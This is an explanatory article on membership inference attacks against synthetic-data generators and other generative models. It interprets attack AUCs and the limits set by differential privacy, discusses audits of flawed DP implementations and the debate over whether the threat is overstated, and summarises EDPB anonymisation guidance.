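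Hyeong, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Membership Inference Attack against Tabular Data*, report much higher AUCs. They attacked CTGAN, TVAE, TableGAN and OCT-GAN, the first a GAN for mixed numeric and categorical columns, the second a VAE and the other two also GANs. Each model trained on four datasets:

- **Adult**, 32,000 census records
- **Alphabank**, 30,000 records from bank telemarketing
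- **King**, 25,000 house sales
- **Surgical**, 13,000 surgical patients

Hyeong and colleagues used the uncalibrated nearest-sample attack and the white-box search from GAN-Leaks. The white-box attack had the higher AUC for all 16 combinations of model and dataset. For CTGAN on Adult without differential privacy, the AUC was 0.77 for the nearest-sample attack and 0.79 for the white-box attack. Both figures come from a modified CTGAN, which they retrained with a simpler loss to compare it with differentially private versions.

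The AUC of 0.77 is hard to believe as a measure of membership, because the attacker had only 100 synthetic records. Even if each were a perfect copy of a different training record, they would expose about 0.3% of a training set the size of Adult. An attacker who recognised those members and guessed on everyone else would get an AUC of about 0.502. In GAN-Leaks, the calibrated attack on PGGAN had an AUC of 0.51 with 64 samples.

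The paper doesn't explain how it chose the non-members. If they differed systematically from the members, 100 synthetic records could be enough to show which group the generator had learned to imitate, as with Zhang's classifier on face collections. A very small training set could also explain the result, but the paper doesn't give its size. Until someone repeats the experiment with a documented random split, 0.77 is poor evidence of how much CTGAN leaks. The average of 0.544 in Synth-MIA is a better guide, even though it is inflated.

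The comparison between the two levels of access is a little more reliable, since both attacks presumably used the same test records. But a difference between the groups other than membership could affect the two attacks unequally, so even the 0.02 gap in AUC may not come from membership.

Training with DP-SGD, or with its variant DP-GAN, which clips weights instead of gradients, lowered both AUCs. The sample-only attack's AUC fell below 0.5, while the white-box attack still worked to some extent, especially against DP-GAN. The noise scales started at 0.00001, which is almost no noise, so clipping and poorer samples may have caused much of the drop. Hyeong and colleagues say that the other datasets showed the same pattern, but the captions for those datasets repeat the four results for models trained on Adult without differential privacy, including the quality scores, which looks like a copying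 error.

Hyeong and colleagues also found that better synthetic data was associated with higher AUCs. They recommend using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far apart the real and synthetic distributions are, as a warning sign. It had a strong negative correlation with the AUC in 13 of 16 cases, but a positive one in the other three. The accuracy of a predictor trained on the synthetic data correlated positively with the AUC in all 16 cases, with correlations from 0.65 to nearly 1.

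Each correlation is for a single model on a single dataset, and the paper doesn't report what varied between the measurements. If it was the number of synthetic records, the correlations are weak evidence about the models. More records train a better predictor and give the attacker more data, so both figures would rise even if the generator stayed the same.

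## What a high AUC says about privacy without differential privacy

A high AUC on a fair test means the model or its samples carry information about which records the developer trained on. The harm depends on what membership reveals and how sure the attacker can be about a particular person.

### When membership reveals something

Membership in a training set can reveal something sensitive even when the record itself contains nothing sensitive. Suppose a research group publishes a generator trained on the genomes of people with schizophrenia, and an employer has a job applicant's genome from a family-history website. If the employer finds out that the genome was in the training set, they learn that the applicant has schizophrenia, which the genome alone doesn't show. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer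 give mental health studies and addiction treatment programmes as examples of such cases.

Membership in a mixed dataset reveals less. If 20% of the patients in a hospital's training set have diabetes, compared with 10% of the population, learning that someone is a member raises the probability that they have diabetes from 10% to 20%.

Membership sometimes reveals almost nothing. Everyone already knows who is in a national census, and an attacker with a scan of a diseased retina can already see the disease. It is hard to see how membership would harm the celebrities in CelebA. A high AUC on their photographs matters mainly as a warning about what the same kind of generator could reveal if a clinic trained it on patient data.

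### The limit that differential privacy sets

Differential privacy limits the AUC of every possible attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. To see why, train many models with a particular record and many without it, then run the attack on each. Under pure ε-differential privacy, where δ is zero, no answer can be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely in one group of models as in the other. For the answers "member" and "non-member", this means

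$$\mathrm{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}, \qquad 1 - \mathrm{FPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,(1 - \mathrm{TPR})$$

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, give the same limits in terms of error rates. On a ROC plot, each limit is a straight line. One rises steeply from the bottom left corner, the other runs more gently to the top right corner, and they meet at

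$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad \mathrm{TPR} = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

No ROC curve can go above these two lines. The area under them is one half plus half the difference between TPR and FPR at the meeting point, so

$$\mathrm{AUC} \leq \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

| ε | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible AUC | 0.525 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |

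The usual test scores many records on one model instead. Swapping a member with a non-member changes one record in the training set, so the probability that the first record outscores the second changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. After the swap, the first record is the non-member and the second is the member. Averaging over random splits therefore gives $\mathrm{AUC} \leq e^{\varepsilon}(1-\mathrm{AUC})$, which rearranges to the same limit.

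The limit holds under several conditions:

- If δ is above zero, the limit becomes $1 - (1-\delta)^2/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. With δ at 0.00001, the difference is negligible.
- Some developers define ε for replacing one record with another, and others for adding or removing one. Replacing a record means removing one and adding one, so in the usual test the add-or-remove version calls for 2ε in the formula. At ε = 1, the limit rises from 0.73 to 0.88.
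- The guarantee usually covers one record. For someone with five photographs in the training set, ε = 1 per photograph becomes ε = 5 for the person, and the limit rises to 0.993.
- Members and non-members must come from the same source.
- The guarantee must cover everything the attacker receives, and the software must implement it correctly.

A measured AUC can also exceed the limit slightly by chance, especially in a small test.

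Training without differential privacy guarantees no upper limit below 1 on an attack's AUC. The discriminator attack of Hayes and colleagues identified every member of the training set for two of their face GANs.

### What an AUC of 0.95 rules out

Turning the formula round gives the smallest ε that is compatible with a given AUC:

$$\varepsilon \geq \ln\frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1-\mathrm{AUC}}$$

An AUC of 0.95 rules out pure differential privacy with ε below about 2.9. If a company claims ε = 1 and an auditor measures that AUC in a fair test, either the code has a bug or the claim covers something different from what the auditor tested. For example, the claim may apply to single records, while the auditor tested for all of a person's records together.

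An AUC can never show that ε is small. An AUC of 0.60 rules out only values of ε below 0.41, and a model with no differential privacy guarantee could produce it.

The TPR and FPR at a single threshold often rule out more values of ε than the AUC does, since $\varepsilon \geq \ln(\mathrm{TPR}/\mathrm{FPR})$ under pure differential privacy. The hypothetical attack that identifies 20% of members with certainty has an AUC of only 0.60, but its TPR of 20.1% at an FPR of 0.1% rules out any ε below 5.3. This is one reason auditors prefer error rates to AUC.

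To allow for chance, Annamalai and colleagues use upper confidence limits for both error rates, so even an attack that makes no mistakes can only rule out values of ε up to some maximum. With 1,000 models trained with the record and 1,000 without it, that maximum is a little under 6.

### An AUC that fell without a real guarantee

Chen and colleagues also attacked a face GAN trained with DP-SGD, which clips each record's gradient and adds noise. They used PGGAN and the same 20,000 CelebA faces as in their main comparison. The AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.59 for the calibrated white-box attack, from 0.58 to 0.56 for the attack with chosen latent codes, and from 0.54 to 0.53 for the attack with samples alone.

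But ε was above 10 billion, with δ at 0.00001. At that ε, the highest AUC the guarantee allows differs from 1 only after more than four billion decimal places, so the guarantee put no practical limit on attacks.

The reason is that the noise was very small. Chen and colleagues clipped gradients to a length of 1 and set the noise scale to 0.0001, the largest value at which the faces still looked good. The noise along the direction of a record's gradient was therefore about a ten-thousandth of the largest change the record could make. Someone who watched the updates during training could easily have spotted that change.

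The attack only had the finished generator, and against this attacker the modified training did help. Clipping probably did most of the work. Chen and colleagues set the limit at the average gradient length they had measured in pretraining, so it would have reduced the influence of records with unusually large gradients. The benefit depended on the size of the training set, as the AUCs of the uncalibrated white-box attack show:

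| Training faces | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| With DP-SGD | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

DP-SGD made almost no difference for training sets of a few hundred faces, where people needed protection most. Chen and colleagues kept the noise and the number of training iterations fixed, so the formal guarantee was even weaker for these small sets.

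The experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that clipping with very little noise weakened one attack on one GAN. This is narrower than their conclusion that differential privacy is effective against their attack. The defense also made training ten times slower and the faces slightly less realistic, with the Fréchet Inception Distance rising from 14.9 to 15.6. They skipped the other GANs because DP-SGD ruined those models' output. The same caution applies to the differentially private models of Hyeong and colleagues, whose noise scales started even lower.

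### Audits of tools that promise differential privacy

Even a small stated ε may not protect anyone if the software has a flaw. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, tested published code for two differentially private table generators. PrivBayes models how columns depend on each other, and PATE-GAN is a GAN with a private discriminator. They set ε to 0.1, which limits the AUC to 0.525.

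The attacker's advantage (TPR minus FPR) was above 0.9 for two of the five unusual hospital patients tested. An attacker who gives only yes-or-no answers has an AUC of one half plus half the advantage, so these results correspond to an AUC above 0.95.

Both programs need the range of each numeric column and the possible values of each category, and the leak occurred because the code, for convenience, read these directly from the private data. If only one patient had a rare category, its appearance in the synthetic table revealed that the patient was in the private data, however much noise the rest of the program added. When Stadler and colleagues supplied the ranges and categories separately, most of the results fell within the limit. They doubt that many data owners could do the same, because owners of rare data seldom have a similar public dataset to take the ranges from.

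Annamalai and colleagues audited six implementations of three methods, training 10,000 models for each experiment. Four of the six had this flaw, including the PrivBayes code that Stadler and colleagues had already reported on. One library also reused its random seed, which made the noise predictable. They found another violation in a GAN that its developers had successfully submitted to a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, where experts had checked the entries.

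The audit results also depended on the attacker's access. For a method called MST, with a guaranteed ε of 4, an attack on the fitted model demonstrated an ε of at least 3.10, while attacks on its synthetic records demonstrated nothing above zero. The audits usually came close to the guaranteed value only under extreme conditions, such as a dataset with just two other records, so these figures don't measure the leak from a typical release.

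Synthetic text can be hard to audit too. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) covers several generators with ε as high as 4 and reports AUCs mostly between 0.5 and 0.65. The highest AUC that ε = 4 allows is 0.98. The gap could mean that the generators leak much less than their guarantee allows, or that the attacks miss most of the leakage.

### Why a low AUC shows only that one attack failed

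Annamalai and colleagues ran two attacks on the same synthetic tables. One used the distance to the nearest synthetic record, a measure that many companies and software libraries use as a privacy check. The other trained a classifier on counts of synthetic records that match the target in selected columns. In nine experiments, the classifier had an AUC of at least 0.95 and exposed a violation, while the distance attack's AUC stayed close to 0.5.

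The distance attack failed because it works only if the generator reproduces something close to the whole record. In the case examined, the target's presence in the data changed the counts, but the nearest synthetic record was about equally far from the target whether or not the target was included.

A publisher who runs only the distance attack can therefore badly underestimate the leak. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) describes a release of synthetic data from a health study that included Oura ring readings. The team tested eight records with the distance attack at ε = 10 and found no meaningful leak. They concluded that the release was robust and that ε = 5 would be fairly conservative. But ε = 10 allows an AUC of up to 0.99995 and ε = 5 allows up to 0.993, so the guarantee does little to support that conclusion, and the rest of the evidence comes from an attack known to miss large leaks.

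Text offers a similar choice of attacks. An auditor can plant a test sentence in the training data and look for synthetic texts that resemble it. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) also describes an attack that counts pairs of neighbouring words across all the synthetic texts. The auditor uses the counts to estimate how likely a word $w$ is to follow a word $v$:

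$$\hat{P}(w \mid v) = \frac{n_{vw} + 1}{n_v + V}$$

Here $n_{vw}$ is the number of times the pair occurs, $n_v$ the number of times $v$ occurs, and $V$ the vocabulary size. The planted sentence's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over its word pairs. A sentence gets a high score if its word pairs are common, even when no single text resembles it. The paper reports that strong membership inference is possible from synthetic text alone.

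Ward and colleagues, who built the Synth-MIA benchmark for tabular data, recommend running many attacks and reporting the worst result. They say this measures the risk exactly if attackers can only use attacks that the publisher knows. Real attackers may use others, so the worst known result is only a lower bound on the leak. It is still much more informative than the result of a single attack, provided that the auditor chooses the strongest attack on one set of records and measures it on another.

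### How often a flagged person is really a member

A high AUC doesn't mean that most people the attack flags are members. That depends on how many of the candidates are members to begin with. If their share is $p$, the share of flagged people who are members, called the precision, is

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{p\,\mathrm{TPR}}{p\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack has a TPR of 10% at an FPR of 1%, and the attacker has 10,000 candidates:

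| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |

The attack has the same AUC in all three rows. Most published tests correspond to the top row, while searching a large population for the few hundred patients in a study is closer to the bottom row.

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 10 here. To raise the probability of membership from 1% to 95%, the attacker needs a ratio of about 1,900. Pure differential privacy caps the ratio at $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a flag can raise a 1% probability to at most 2.7% when ε is 1 and 17% when ε is 3.

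Training without differential privacy puts no cap on the ratio of true positive rate to FPR. Against small diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini, Hayes and colleagues identified 44% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, a ratio of 440. About 82% of the examples it flagged would be members if 1% of the candidates were, and 98% if 10% were.

The starting probability also depends on what the attacker already knows. A former colleague who knows that someone attended the clinic during the study might start at 30%. A flag with a ratio of 10 would raise the probability to 81%.

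Even an unreliable flag can cause harm. Suppose 1% of the employer's applicants are in the schizophrenia dataset and 1% of the others also have the illness. With the attack in the table, a flag raises the probability that an applicant has schizophrenia from 2% to 10%, so an employer who rejected everyone flagged would mostly reject people who don't have the illness.

### Is the threat overstated?

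Jebreel and colleagues think it is. They reviewed 13 attacks on classifiers, whose original papers reported tests on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. They asked whether each attack would be reliable and practical to run against a model someone might really deploy.

Only 16 of the 61 combinations reached a precision of at least 95% when 10% of the candidates were members. For example, one early attack on CIFAR-100 had a precision of 97% when half the candidates were members, but only 78% when 10% were. Most of the target models were also unrealistic. The papers gave enough information to check both overfitting and accuracy in 37 combinations, and only seven of these had a model that was reasonably accurate and not badly overfitted. No attack met all the conditions on any dataset.

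They also describe a "membership paradox". If the training set is only a sample of the population, anyone can plausibly deny being a member, because the person in the data could be someone else with the same known attributes. Everyone is already known to be a member if the training set covers the whole population.

This argument works against an attacker who knows a few facts about someone and wants to infer another, but not for the schizophrenia genomes. They are a small sample of the population and the list of members is private, but nobody except an identical twin shares the applicant's genome, so denial would depend on the attack's false positives.

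The review's conclusions also don't transfer directly to generators, which Jebreel and colleagues leave to future work. They count an attack as computationally demanding if it needs two or more extra models. That makes sense for a large classifier, but an attacker could easily train dozens of small table generators. They also exclude overfitted models because developers try to avoid them, but a hospital with 500 patients may be unable to avoid overfitting.

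Stadler and colleagues argue that average results hide the people most at risk. They tested three generators without differential privacy, each trained on 1,000 records and producing 1,000 synthetic ones. They attacked five randomly chosen records and five outliers from each of two datasets, one of hospital patients and one of census records. The outliers had rare categories or extreme values, such as very large hospital bills. The attacker had 10,000 reference records and trained ten shadow models.

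The random records had almost complete protection, but most of the outliers did not. With CTGAN, a GAN for tables, one hospital patient had almost no protection, with an attacker's advantage above 0.995. At face value, that means an FPR below 0.5% and a TPR above 99.5%. Even if only 1% of the candidates were members, flagging this patient as a member would be right at least two thirds of the time. An AUC averaged over all records would hardly change if only a few people were this exposed.

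Stadler and colleagues chose the outliers because they looked vulnerable, so the results don't show how common such exposure is. They also assumed an attacker who knew the training algorithm and had good reference data. But the critics' main objections, false positives and cost, are weak when applied to the worst-affected patient.

Jebreel and colleagues are probably right about typical records in a large, well-trained model. But they acknowledge earlier findings that some records remain vulnerable even without overfitting, and for a small medical dataset, the safety of a release should be judged by the risk to those records.

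The two groups also disagree about what publishers should do. Jebreel and colleagues advise against differential privacy in most cases because it makes models less accurate. They note that even a 1% loss can matter in medicine, and prefer to target the risky parts of the data, for example by replacing outlying values with synthetic ones.

Stadler and colleagues agree that differential privacy has significant drawbacks, but they found that publishers can't predict which records a generator will expose. Their simplest generator draws each column independently, so it should lose the relationships between columns. On the census data, an attack that used correlations between columns still had an advantage above 0.68 against one outlier. An attack based on simple summary statistics had an advantage of at most 0.36, and a different outlier was most exposed to it. A publisher who protects only the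 obvious outliers could miss other vulnerable records.

### What regulators say about membership inference

European data protection law, the GDPR, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a hospital that can show its synthetic records are anonymous can share them much more widely. The most detailed official guidance is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted in July. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the public consultation.

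Under the draft, data is anonymous if it meets three criteria. It must not contain a combination of values unique to one person, allow anyone to link it to other data about a person, or allow a "specific and meaningful" inference about a person. Data that fails any of these criteria needs further analysis.

Membership inference comes under the third criterion. In the draft's example, someone analyses a supposedly anonymous dataset about a rowing club and infers that Alex is in it, which reveals that Alex belongs to the club. Knowing that someone is in a dataset can also help reveal something more sensitive. In another example, a table counts diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows those details about a neighbour, and knows the neighbour is in the data, may be able to work out the neighbour's diagnosis.

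The EDPB explicitly applies this criterion to AI models and synthetic data. Its passages on membership inference and the effectiveness of attacks don't give an AUC or an ε that counts as safe, but they contain three ideas that affect how to read an AUC.

A dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, and an attack can succeed even if it works against only one person. An average AUC near 0.5 therefore can't show whether a dataset is anonymous, which supports the argument of Stadler and colleagues.

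The attacker also needs enough confidence to treat that person differently. For example, the EDPB doesn't count it as a successful attack when someone infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation, but only one inference is accurate and there is no way to tell which. Jebreel and colleagues also argue that precision matters, although the EDPB's draft doesn't require their 95% precision.

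Finally, an inference counts only if it relies on the person's own data rather than on facts about the population. An auditor can check this by producing the release again without that person's record and seeing whether the inference still works. The same comparison defines differential privacy. Training a generator is random, so a single retrained model could mislead, and the auditor would need to repeat the comparison many times.

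The law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. For example, a company that has only synthetic samples might be unable to identify anyone, while a partner with the generator's weights or good reference data could. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make attacks easier, so an attack that is impractical today may become practical later.

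The EDPB's earlier Opinion 28/2024 deals directly with AI models. According to Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's Guidance on AI Models and Data Protection*, a model can count as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, taking membership inference into account. Jebreel and colleagues note that NIST in the US and the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, also treat membership inference as a possible breach of the confidentiality of training data.

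A hospital that reported only an average AUC of 0.51 would therefore have weak evidence that its synthetic records are anonymous. Under the EDPB's draft, it would have stronger evidence if it retrained the generator with and without its most unusual patients, ran several attacks on each version, and reported how confidently the best attack identifies any of those patients.
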